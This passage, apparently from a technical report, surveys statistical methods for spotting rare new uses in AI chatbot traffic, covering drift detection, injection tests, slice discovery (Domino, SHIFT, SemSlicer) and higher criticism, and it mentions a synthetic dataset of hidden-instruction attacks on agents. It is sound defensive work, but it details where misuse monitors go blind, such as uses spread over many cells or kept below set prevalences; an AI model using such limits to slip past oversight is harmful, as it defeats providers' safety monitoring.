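Telling the detector which changes are acceptable can reduce unwanted alarms. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, give the example of a wildlife camera. Its night photographs show wolves and owls under dark skies, so they differ from a reference sample that includes daytime pictures. The operator doesn't want an alarm every night, but does want one if an owl appears by day.

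Their detector compares examples only with others from a similar *context*, such as the time of day. It tests whether

P_new(X | C) = P_ref(X | C)

for each context C that occurs in the new data, where X is the example. The contexts themselves may become more or less common without causing an alarm. To measure the difference in each context, the detector uses the squared MMD, and it averages the results over the contexts in the new data.

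The context can also be membership of a subpopulation. In one experiment, Cobb and Van Looveren drew data from two overlapping groups and used a clustering model to estimate which group each example belonged to. The detector flagged changes in the position or spread of one group, but not changes in the groups' relative sizes. In another experiment, with photographs from six broad classes, it outperformed an ordinary MMD test when the photographs within only one or two classes had changed. When three or more classes had changed, the two methods performed equally well.

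The choice of context is crucial for detecting new uses. Time of day, language or country would be sensible choices because they explain much of the ordinary variation in traffic. Topic would be a dangerous choice because, if requests about water-pump controllers were a known subpopulation and rose from twenty to several hundred a week, the detector would treat the increase as acceptable. It could still raise an alarm if the content of those requests changed, or if the new use fell outside every known group. Even then, the average weights each context by its share of new traffic, so a change in a context with 1 in 100,000 requests would hardly affect the result.

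### Designing an injection test for AI traffic

An injection test could measure how well a provider's monitor finds rare uses. The tester would choose a use, such as questions about one kind of industrial controller, and remove any existing examples from the reference sample. A language model would write conversations for that use, and the tester would mix them into ordinary traffic at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on down to 1 in a million. In a sample of 10 million requests, that ranges from 100,000 injected conversations down to 10. These would go through the same labelling, embedding and clustering as all other traffic.

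The tester has to set the alarm threshold before any injection, using traffic without the new use. The tester then repeats each mixture many times, varying both the injected conversations and the ordinary traffic, and plots the share of runs with an alarm against prevalence. With 100 runs, an estimated power of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Recording whether the monitor identified the right cell would also be useful, since an alarm that leads a reviewer to the wrong requests is of little help.

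The false positive rate is harder to measure than the power. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A monitor that compares one week with the next produces only 52 real comparisons a year. Randomly splitting one week's traffic produces as many runs as the tester likes, but those runs leave out the ordinary changes between weeks.

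These changes can be large. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They used MAUVE, a measure on which lower scores mean that two sets of texts differ more. Earlier and later prompts scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places only 0.05, while random splits of the data scored much higher. A threshold based on random splits would therefore cause constant alarms. The tester should set it by comparing past periods, including some with holidays, product launches and new groups of users.

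Recent tests on text and logs have used easier conditions. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) simulates a chatbot that sorts 3,000 prompts a week into five categories. Its test uses a version of the Rényi divergence that gives extra weight to large relative changes in small categories, and it detects the simulated drift almost every time. But at that volume, a use that made up 1 in 10,000 prompts would appear about once every three weeks, so no test could detect it quickly from counts.

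*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) comes closer to an injection test. It used a language model to write computer logs that contained a small number of threats from a company's own staff, about 1% of events according to *OrgForge-IT* (2026). The first run was invalid because the logs given to a language model for analysis still contained the correct answers. The study also found that several common statistics were misleading on such unbalanced data. Accuracy can mislead, for example, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time when 1% of events are threats.

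### When synthetic conversations are too alike

Synthetic conversations can make a monitor look better than it is. A language model that receives the same instructions thousands of times tends to produce similar texts, which lie close together in embedding space and fall into a single cell. Real users with the same purpose write in different languages, give different amounts of detail and may disguise what they want.

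Suppose a cell normally receives 1,000 out of 10 million requests, and the monitor raises an alarm at 1,100, which gives a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000. The table compares two tests, one in which every injected conversation falls into that cell and one in which only a fifth do.

| Prevalence | Injected conversations | Power if all fall into the cell | Power if a fifth do |
|---|---|---|---|
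| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | About 50% | Under 1% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the monitor catches the new use about half the time when the test conversations are uniform, but it would almost always miss the more varied version. The two tests nearly agree at the other prevalences, so the error from using uniform conversations is largest near the detection limit that the test is supposed to find.

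Checking for duplicates can miss details that many synthetic attacks share. *AgentDrift* (2026) analyses a synthetic collection of attacks on AI agents, in which malicious instructions are hidden in the data that an agent reads. Of the 7,036 malicious texts, 99.7% were unique, yet 28.9% mentioned an address at the same invented internet domain. A detector could therefore catch more than a quarter of the attacks by learning that domain name. *AgentDrift* recommends masking such details during testing.

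Synthetic requests can also differ from real ones in less obvious ways. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five leading models recommended software packages that don't exist. All five did so more often for prompts written by a language model than for real questions from programmers. The paper tentatively suggests that synthetic prompts are less like the models' training data. If an embedding reflects the same difference, a monitor may detect the style of the synthetic text instead of the new use.

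A control experiment can show whether the monitor is reacting to the style of synthetic text. The tester replaces some ordinary conversations with synthetic versions of the same conversations, at the same rates as in the main test. If the monitor raises more alarms, it is reacting to the style. Levit and colleagues ran a related check by asking a model to tell synthetic requests from human ones. A result close to chance on that check wouldn't rule out the problem, because a model that judges one request at a time could miss a similarity that becomes obvious when thousands of requests fall into the same cell.

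Using several language models, varied instructions and some conversations written by people would make the injected group more diverse. To generate company logs, *OrgForge-IT* instead uses an ordinary program to simulate the events and a language model only for the wording, so contradictions between logs can't reveal the threats.

Testers can also avoid synthetic text by using a topic that actually emerged. *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers* (2026) reconstructs a stream of news articles day by day and looks for articles that belonged to no topic when they appeared but later became part of one. A provider could do the same with old traffic by choosing a use that is now common, finding its earliest examples and adding them to earlier weeks at known rates. These examples would have the variety of real requests, but they would come only from uses that grew large enough for someone to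 notice. The choice of embedding would also influence which early requests counted as examples. The news study addresses this embedding problem by repeating the reconstruction with several embedding models and measuring how far they agree.

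## Finding groups nobody named in advance: slice discovery from Domino to SHIFT

DriftInspector could list its subgroups because every record came with named attributes. A chatbot request has none, and an injection test covers only groups the tester has already thought of. *Slice discovery* searches text or images for meaningful groups that nobody has named in advance. Researchers developed it to find where a model makes mistakes, so it needs some adaptation before it can find new uses.

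Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, stated the problem formally. A method receives a trained model and a set of examples, each with an input x and a correct label y. A slice S is a group whose members share something a person would recognise, and for which

accuracy on S < accuracy outside S − δ

where δ is a chosen gap. The method returns several functions ψ, each of which marks some examples as members of one group. It succeeds if, for every true slice S, at least one of these functions satisfies

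P(x belongs to S | ψ marks x) > β

for a chosen threshold β. The marked examples must mostly belong to the slice, but the function may miss many of its members. That would be good enough for monitoring, since a reviewer may need only a few clear examples to recognise a new use.

### How Domino finds and names a slice

Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, first turns each input into an embedding. For photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together, which gives a picture of a dog an embedding close to that of the word "dog".

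Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of groups. Each group j has a size, a position and spread in the embedding space, and its own typical labels and predictions. The fit maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ its correct label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. If γ is 0, the labels and predictions drop out and this is ordinary clustering. A larger γ favours groups in which the model keeps making the same mistake. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate birds with sky may report birds in photographs of empty sky. These photographs look alike, have the label "no bird" and received the prediction "bird", so they tend to form a group.

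To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for its most common class, and searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the description would mostly repeat the class name.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each contained a slice on which a model did badly because the slice was rare, because many of its labels were wrong, or because the model relied on a clue that was misleading there. For some cases, they simulated the model's predictions and scattered errors outside the slice at random, so that a method wouldn't lose points for finding a real weakness there.

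In 2022, Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. For rare slices in photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first 35% of the time. Because it missed almost two thirds of the known slices, it can't show that a model has no slices beyond those it finds.

When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP embeddings with the internal representation of the classifier under test, the share of correct examples among the top ten fell by nearly 15 percentage points. The drop was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading clue, presumably because its representation then had to include that clue. A provider looking for unexpected uses should therefore prefer a general embedding to one trained for a particular task.

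The "rare" slices made up between 1% and 10% of a class, and Eyuboglu and colleagues left smaller ones to future work. The mixture model would probably miss much smaller groups. If a use makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten of them. Domino describes each group's spread with a covariance matrix, which has 8,256 separate entries in 128 dimensions, too many to estimate from ten requests. The model is also fitted to describe the data as a whole, so splitting a big topic in two will usually improve the fit more than giving ten requests their own group.

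### Slices that look convincing and mislead

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether slices help people draw correct conclusions. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. They produced 20 slices with Domino, 20 with a similar method called PlaneSpot and 20 by picking misclassified photographs at random.

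Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices, without knowing where they came from. For each slice, a student looked at the top 20 photographs and described a group on which the model seemed to do badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other photographs that matched the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object.

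| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Photographs matching the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference in correctness between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino seems to help, but about a quarter of the hypotheses based on its slices were wrong.

Hypotheses based on coherent slices were no more likely to be correct than those based on messy ones. The correlation between the number of matching photographs and whether the hypothesis was correct was only 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

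This happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of stop signs, whether or not there is snow. Among 1,000 snowy photographs of stop signs, the model will miss the sign in about 300, and an algorithm can easily return 20 of those as a slice. Every photograph in the slice shows snow and a sign the model missed, even though snow has no effect on the error rate.

People also interpreted the same slice differently. The three students who saw each slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three disagreed for 30%. A provider that shows each suspicious group to only one reviewer may therefore get a fairly arbitrary description.

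The study was small, and the researchers left out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they couldn't find 15 matching photographs for each. Some of those hypotheses probably described rare groups, so the results provide little evidence about the groups that are hardest to check.

### Tighter slices and fuller tests

Some later work tried to make slices more coherent. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and look for a set of examples that has both high losses and many internal links. Their program gives example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

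Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets how much the links count. On 886 test cases from the Domino benchmark, 61% of the method's top ten examples belonged to the true slice when that slice was rare, compared with 53% of Domino's.

Yu and colleagues also tried the method on online comments. The classifier recognised 61% of toxic comments overall but only 25% of those in the slice the method found. ChatGPT compared ten comments from the slice with ten other toxic comments and described those in the slice as defending marginalised groups. The researchers confirmed that this description fitted the slice, but that doesn't show that the classifier fails on such comments in general. Johnson and colleagues had found the same problem.

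The method also returns a slice of a fixed size, which the user has to choose. If that size is 1% of the data and the group of interest makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, at least 99% of the slice will be other requests.

A more direct answer to Johnson and colleagues is to test a hypothesis on every example that matches it. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, did this with models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Slices on which the models did unusually well or badly suggested that the models were relying on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. The researchers then compared the models' accuracy for men and women. It was significantly higher for one sex on ordinary test data, but the difference was no longer significant when the same share of men and women had drains.

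Olesen and colleagues could use existing labels for the drains. When text has no such labels, a language model can supply them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which turns a phrase such as "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every text. In the best fully automatic version, GPT-4 labels eight examples, and a smaller, cheaper model uses them as a guide to label the rest. SemSlicer can include a comment about Saudi Arabia or Turkey that a search for "Muslim" and "Islam" would miss.

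Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups with known members. Another model did significantly worse than average on seven of these groups. Using SemSlicer's labels, the researchers identified all seven, with one false alarm. The labels were less accurate for small groups. The average F1 score, which combines the share of marked texts that belong to the group with the share of members found, was 72% overall but 57% for the eight groups that made up between 0.5% and 2.9% of their dataset. Some of this drop came from mistakes in the human labels. When the researchers checked 40 apparent false positives, they judged that 24 did belong.

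Small groups are hard for any labeller, for the same reason that outlier detectors produce mostly false alarms. A labeller might recognise 90% of a group's members and wrongly mark 1% of other texts. If the group makes up 10% of the data, 91% of the marked texts belong to it, but if it makes up 1 in 10,000 texts, less than 1% do.

The labels could still be useful for counting. By the formula for a single cell, a new use that makes up 1 in 10,000 requests would produce an excess of five standard deviations over a 1% background after about 31 million requests. SemSlicer cost about $1.70 for 6,000 texts, so labelling all 31 million would cost around $9,000 at 2024 prices, which a large provider could easily afford. The labeller's error rate would have to stay very stable, though, since a rise in false positives from 1% to 1.01% would look almost the same as the new use.

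Someone still has to name the group. *LLM as Dataset Analyst* (Luo, An and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to suggest ways to divide a dataset after reading samples of image captions. Luo, An and colleagues explain that sampling works because there are few useful dimensions and each appears in many images. But a small sample will probably contain no examples of a rare use.

### SHIFT: has any subgroup become much worse?

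Unlike the methods above, which use one dataset, SHIFT, by Singh and colleagues, compares two, such as last year's and this year's. The user chooses a minimum prevalence, written here as ε_min, and a tolerance τ for lost performance. SHIFT then tests whether performance has dropped by more than τ in any subgroup with prevalence above ε_min.

For a subgroup A, let ℓ be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The change in the error rate within A is

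E_new[ℓ | A] − E_ref[ℓ | A]

SHIFT divides this change into two parts and tests each against τ. In a *covariate shift*, inputs that were always difficult become more common within the subgroup. In an *outcome shift*, the model makes more mistakes on the same kind of input.

Singh and colleagues call the largest such difference the *maximum conditional mean discrepancy*. It differs from the ordinary MMD, whose signal shrinks with the size of the group, because it divides by the subgroup's share of the data. A comparable version without that division is

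E_new[ℓ × 1_A] − E_ref[ℓ × 1_A]

where 1_A is 1 for members of A and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the error rate in a subgroup rises from 10% to 30%. If the subgroup makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, the undivided difference is 0.002 percentage points. The conditional difference is 20 points, whatever the size of the subgroup.

The conditional comparison is much more efficient, even though a smaller group adds noise. Detecting this rise at five standard deviations takes about 190 members of the subgroup in each period. The table shows how many requests detection requires if the monitor already knows the subgroup and can tell which answers were wrong, assuming a 10% error rate for all other traffic.

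| Subgroup's share of traffic | Requests per period, overall error rate | Requests per period, error rate within the subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47,000 | 3,800 |
| 1% | 1.1 million | 19,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 110 million | 190,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 billion | 1.9 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 trillion | 19 million |

SHIFT splits the data in two because the subgroup isn't known in advance. On the first part, machine-learning models estimate how likely an error is for each input in each period. For an outcome shift, the candidate subgroup is all inputs whose estimated chance of error rises by more than τ. SHIFT then uses the second part to measure the actual increase in the subgroup's error rate. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) similarly says that researchers using slice discovery on language models should keep the search for a group separate from the test that confirms it.

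Testing one candidate group avoids the false alarms that come from testing thousands, but the candidate has to match the affected group fairly closely. If nine tenths of its members are unaffected, a rise of 20 percentage points among the rest shows up as a rise of only two points across the whole candidate group.

Singh and colleagues simulated data with ten variables and changed the outcomes in a subgroup that made up 7.8% of the data, which lowered overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. With 2,000 examples from each period and a false positive rate of 5%, SHIFT detected the change 56% of the time, a kernel-based independence test 26% and the MMD 6%, which is hardly better than chance. When the inputs changed instead, SHIFT detected the change 94% of the time, the independence test 0% and the MMD 46%. These percentages come from only 25 simulated datasets. The simulations also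 don't isolate the benefit of the conditional average, because kernel methods tend to do poorly with many variables, as Singh and colleagues note.

The real examples involved much larger groups. A model that predicted public health insurance coverage from census data was 13.7 percentage points less accurate in Louisiana than in Nebraska, where it was first used. SHIFT found a subgroup, making up 50.6% of the Louisiana data, for which accuracy fell by 19.4 points. Updating the model only for that subgroup worked at least as well overall as retraining it for everyone, and it avoided the harm that full retraining did to another subgroup.

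In the other main example, the researchers moved a model that predicts hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup making up 41.8% of the data. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as a possible cause, and the researchers found that these visits were counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected this, the covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any subgroup.

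SHIFT can also use text embeddings. Singh and colleagues compared a toxicity classifier's accuracy on comments that mentioned women with its accuracy on other comments. It was only 1.3 points less accurate on the comments about women, but SHIFT found evidence that accuracy had dropped by more than five points in some subgroup of at least 5%. GPT-4o and a manual review suggested that this subgroup contained more discussion of politics, race and identity.

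SHIFT is therefore good for finding out who is affected when accuracy drops, especially when the cause might be a simple data problem. None of these experiments involved a group nearly as rare as 1 in 10,000.

### Substitutes for errors in AI traffic

All of these methods need data on which examples a model got wrong, or at least a loss for each example. Like DDM and the other detectors that monitor errors, they can't search chatbot traffic for new uses unless the provider finds a substitute for that data.

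One substitute is to label each request as *new* or *reference*, depending on when it arrived. These labels require no annotation and are always correct. In Domino, they could replace the ground-truth labels, and the predictions would be left out. In the method of Yu and colleagues, the loss could be 1 for new requests and 0 for reference requests. Either method would then look for groups that consist mostly of new traffic.

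However, the period a request comes from is a weaker signal than a model error. If a model is wrong on 80% of a slice and 10% of everything else, a handful of examples is enough to show the difference. When a group doubles in size, the share of its requests that come from the new period rises only from half to two thirds. Reaching a difference of five standard deviations then takes 225 requests from the group, even if the group was chosen in advance. For a group with no earlier examples, it takes only 25.

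The period also contains no information about harm, so the largest groups these methods found would mostly be popular new features, news events and school assignments. SHIFT can't use the period as its loss, because the difference in loss between new and reference traffic would then be 1 for every subgroup.

The other substitute is a concern score, a language model's rating of how worrying each request is. Anthropic's tool Clio gives such scores to clusters of conversations. SHIFT could use the score directly in place of the loss to test whether requests in any subgroup have become more worrying on average.

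This would remove most harmless trends, but it would also miss uses that the scoring model doesn't recognise as dangerous. A question about the manual of a water-pump controller will get a low score even if it is part of an attack. Dividing by the subgroup's size also removes information about growth. If questions about pump controllers become twenty times as common but remain equally worrying, their average score doesn't change.

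The table shows how each substitute would respond to four changes, assuming enough data and an embedding that separates pump-controller questions from other traffic.

| Change in traffic | Label for new or reference traffic | Average concern score within each subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| A new image tool becomes popular | Alarm | No alarm |
| Ordinary-looking questions about pump controllers become twenty times as common | Alarm | No alarm |
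| Questions about pump controllers become openly harmful, but no more common | Alarm only if the embedding separates harmful questions from harmless ones | Alarm |
| An openly harmful use appears with no earlier examples | Alarm | No earlier average for comparison |

A provider could combine the two by finding groups that have grown and reading the highest-scoring ones first. Reviewers would also have to read some low-scoring groups, since the pump-controller questions would otherwise stay at the bottom of the list.

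Concern scores can also recreate the problem with snowy photographs. If an algorithm collects the most worrying requests about locks, the group will look coherent and alarming to a reviewer, even if requests about locks are no more worrying overall than before. To check, the provider could use a SemSlicer-style question to find all requests about locks from both periods and compare their scores. The same version of the scoring model has to score both sets of requests, because an update could change the scores even if use stayed the same.

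A reviewer who has found a few real examples can use them to find more. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person judges whether selected examples belong to a slice, and a classifier learns from those answers. This approach could help with very small groups, but something else has to find the first examples.

### Why a minimum size is necessary, and what it hides

SHIFT needs a minimum group size. Without one, you could always select a few requests that the model got wrong and call them a subgroup with a 100% error rate. Testing on separate data removes groups that exist only because of this selection, but error rates measured on tiny groups remain unreliable. If the true error rate is 10%, a group of four examples has about a 5% chance of containing at least two errors, so among 100,000 such groups, roughly 5,000 would have an error rate of 50% or more by chance.

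Singh and colleagues recommend setting the minimum prevalence so that it corresponds to at least 100 examples. With 10,000 requests, the minimum can be as low as 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes ten million requests, which a large provider has and could probably afford to score.

The minimum is also meant to prevent alarm fatigue, where people ignore alarms because there are too many. The user sets the minimum group size, and SHIFT ignores changes in any smaller group. This makes sense for a hospital checking whether a model still works for its patients. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the minimum was 5%. On a service with a billion requests a day, that would exclude every group with fewer than 50 million. The harm from a dangerous use depends on the number of requests and what they enable, so its share of total traffic is a poor measure of whether it matters.

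Lowering the minimum doesn't solve the problem for a completely new use. A subgroup has to exceed ε_min in both periods, so SHIFT, like DriftInspector, can detect such a use only as part of a broader subgroup that already existed. If the new use makes up 1% of that subgroup and its concern score is 0.5 higher, the subgroup's average rises by only 0.005, which is below the tolerance of 0.02 or 0.05 used in the two main real-data studies.

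The test for covariate shifts also requires that every kind of input in the new data could have occurred in the reference data. To meet this requirement, Singh and colleagues suggest restricting the new data to the range that both periods share. This is reasonable when comparing accuracy, because inputs that never occurred before have no earlier accuracy to compare against. In a search for new uses, however, it would discard the requests that the provider wants to find. The provider could set the excluded requests aside and check them with an outlier detector.

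## The mathematical limit on finding a few changed cells among many

SHIFT tests a single candidate subgroup, but a monitor that counts the requests in every cell tests all the cells. Suppose it divides 2.5 million requests into 100,000 cells, each of which normally holds 25. As in the earlier example, a given cell reaches a count of 50 or more by chance about seven times in a million. Checking all 100,000 cells once for counts that high therefore produces about 0.7 false alarms on average, and at least one about half the time.

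### Correcting for 100,000 tests

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable overall false positive rate by the number of tests. With 100,000 cells and an overall rate of 5%, each cell is allowed a false positive rate of one in two million, which raises the alarm threshold from 50 requests to 54. The power to detect a cell that has doubled falls from about 52% to about 30%, and a cell has to reach about 64 requests before the monitor detects it 90% of the time. This is a fairly small loss of sensitivity for monitoring so many cells instead of one. The correction also remains valid when cells depend on one another, as long as each cell's p-value is correct.

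A less strict approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all flagged cells. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ kα/n

where n is the number of cells and α the chosen rate, then flags the k cells with the smallest p-values. Suppose 100 cells have doubled. With a Bonferroni threshold, the monitor flags about 30 of them and almost never an unchanged cell. With a false discovery rate of 5%, the threshold drops to 48 requests, and the monitor flags about 63 of them along with three unchanged cells. If only one cell has doubled, the two thresholds are practically the same, so this approach does little for a new use that falls into one cell. Harmless changes elsewhere would lower the threshold, but the new use would then be one of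 many flagged cells.

The procedure works if the p-values are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. When a monitor compares many groups with the same reference sample, an unusual reference sample affects every comparison. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) shows how to reuse one reference sample safely. The user chooses a scoring method and a quantile, such as the median. For each group, the p-value is calculated by pooling the group with the reference sample and finding how often a random group of the same size from that pool would have a quantile at least as high. Lee and colleagues proved that these p-values have the right kind of dependence, so the procedure controls the false discovery rate exactly, whatever the distribution of scores. The groups must be independent, and the user must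 choose the scoring method without looking at the data.

In simulations with 100 reference examples and groups of 30 to 50, the method was about as powerful as a test that relied on the data being normal with a known variance. A provider could use it to compare groups that ought to look alike, such as customers of the same product, on a score for how worrying their requests are. It suits topic cells less well, because they already differ from the overall reference sample. A new use that makes up a tenth of a customer's requests will barely move the median, so it would be better to compare a high quantile. The simulations covered at most 200 groups.

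### How weak a change can be

Both corrections are designed to find cells that stand out individually. A new use might instead raise many cells slightly, for example because people phrase the same request in different ways. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, studied how weak such changes can be before every test fails. One application they had in mind was detecting a bioweapon attack early, when a few places report slightly more of some symptom but none looks alarming yet.

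To apply their model, turn each count into a score by subtracting 25 and dividing by 5, the standard deviation. In this section, n is the number of cells and not the number of requests. If nothing has changed, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If something has changed, a fraction n^(−β) of the cells has a mean of

μ = √(2r log n)

instead, where log is the natural logarithm. A larger β makes changed cells rarer, and a larger r makes the change in each one stronger. The highest score that chance produces among n cells is roughly √(2 log n), or 4.8 for 100,000 cells, so when r is below 1 the changed cells are hard to pick out.

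Building on work by the mathematician Yuri Ingster, Donoho and Jin give this *detection boundary*:

r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

As n grows, some test can make both false alarms and missed changes arbitrarily rare if r is above the boundary, but every test becomes no better than guessing if r is below it.

The boundary comes from counting high scores. Consider all scores above √(2q log n), for some q between r and 1. Leaving out factors that grow slowly, about n^(1−q) unchanged cells exceed this level, with a standard deviation of about n^((1−q)/2). About n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) changed cells exceed it as well. Measured in standard deviations, the excess is therefore n to the power of

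(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)²

and it grows with n if this exponent is positive. When r is below 1/4, the best choice is q = 4r, which makes the exponent r − (β − 1/2). When r is larger, the best choice is q = 1, because chance produces hardly any scores beyond that level, and the exponent is (1 − β) − (1 − √r)². Setting each expression to zero gives the two parts of the boundary.

A test based only on the largest score always uses q = 1, so it works only when r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))², even when β is below 3/4. Donoho and Jin proved that false discovery rate control has the same limit.

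If 100 of 100,000 cells change, β is 0.6 and the boundary is r = 0.1. This corresponds to a shift of √(0.2 × 11.5), or about 1.5 standard deviations. A test of the largest score needs a shift of about 1.8. If 10 cells change, β is 0.8 and both limits are about 2.65 standard deviations. The table also shows the total number of requests from the new use when it reaches the lower of the two limits.

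| Changed cells | Limit for the best test | Limit for the largest score | New requests at the lower limit | Share of 2.5 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 760 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 330 | 1 in 7,700 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 130 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 24 | 1 in 104,000 |

Even with the best possible test, a use spread over 100 cells has to be about 30 times as common to be detected as one that falls into a single cell. Choosing cells that keep a use together therefore helps far more than finding a better way to combine the cells' scores.

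Some familiar tests, such as the chi-squared test, do much worse. The chi-squared test compares a table of counts with expected values by adding up the squared scores of all cells. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2015) proves that this test has no power in the limit when β is above 1/2 and r is constant, because the noise from unchanged cells overwhelms the signal. It also shows that the normal boundary holds for Poisson counts if the expected counts are well above log n. In this example, the expected count of 25 is only about twice log n. An unchanged cell's score would reach 5 about three times in ten million under the normal distribution, but about seven times in a million under the Poisson distribution, so a monitor should calculate its p-values from the Poisson.

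### Higher criticism

When β and r are known, the best test compares the probability of the data with and without the change, but a monitor wouldn't know either number. *Higher criticism* reaches the same boundary without them. Donoho and Jin took the idea from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level, even though chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

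Tukey's statistic measures how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin calculate it at every significance level α up to some maximum and take the largest value:

HC = max over α of √n × (share of p-values below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

For example, among 100,000 unchanged cells, about 100 will have a p-value below 0.001, with a standard deviation of 10. If 150 cells do, the statistic is at least 5, even if no single cell is remarkable.

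Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, of which 1,000 were shifted by about 2.04. Over 100 repetitions, higher criticism clearly separated these datasets from ones with no shifted scores. A Bonferroni test with a false positive rate of 5% would detect the change only about 40% of the time. In this example, the evidence is strongest among scores well above 2.04. About 230 scores would exceed 3.5 by chance, and the shifted scores add about 70, an excess of 4.7 standard deviations. Counting all scores above 2.04 gives an excess of only 3.4 standard deviations.

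### Real samples need larger shifts

These boundaries are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the number of cells grows without limit. Donoho and Jin warn that detection near the boundary can require enormous samples. When β is exactly 1/2, any positive r is detectable in theory. But for r = 0.05, they calculated an expected excess of 1.6 standard deviations with a million scores and 2.3 with 10 billion, still below the theoretical alarm threshold of 2.5.

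A monitor with 100,000 cells is also far from the theoretical limit. In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n, because a single tiny p-value can otherwise dominate the statistic. In simulations with 125,000 scores, the version that ignores these p-values needed a threshold of 3.3 for a 5% false positive rate and 5.0 for a 0.1% rate, while the original version needed 4.75 and about 31.

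With 100 cells shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the expected excess at the best significance level is only about 0.6. It reaches 3.3 when the shift is about 2.4 standard deviations, but a Bonferroni test already detects the change almost half the time at that size. The theoretical difference between 1.5 and 1.8 therefore has little practical value here. Higher criticism becomes more useful with millions of cells and hundreds of changed ones.

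### Knowing that something changed, and knowing where

Higher criticism tests whether any cell has changed. It may raise an alarm because 150 cells have low p-values when chance would produce 100, but it can't distinguish the extra 50 from the rest. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review describes false discovery rate control as suited to rare but strong signals, and higher criticism as suited to signals that are both rare and weak. When signals are weak, false discovery rate control still limits false alarms but produces very few discoveries.

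Locating the changed cells takes a larger shift. Suppose 100 cells have changed, and a reviewer wants a list that contains half of them and no more unchanged cells than changed ones. About 50 of 100,000 normally distributed scores exceed 3.3 standard deviations by chance, so the shift has to be about 3.3 standard deviations for half of the changed cells to exceed that threshold too. With 10 changed cells, the shift has to be about 3.9 standard deviations.

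Something harmless has nearly always changed in AI traffic, so finding the changed cells matters much more than knowing that some exist. A provider would usually learn nothing new from a higher criticism alarm. However, the level α at which the statistic peaks separates the most informative p-values from the others, which suggests a shortlist of cells. Donoho and Kipnis (2020) note in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* that earlier work used such a set to choose features for telling two groups apart. When the changes are weak, though, most of the shortlisted cells will be unchanged.

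### When the baseline is uncertain

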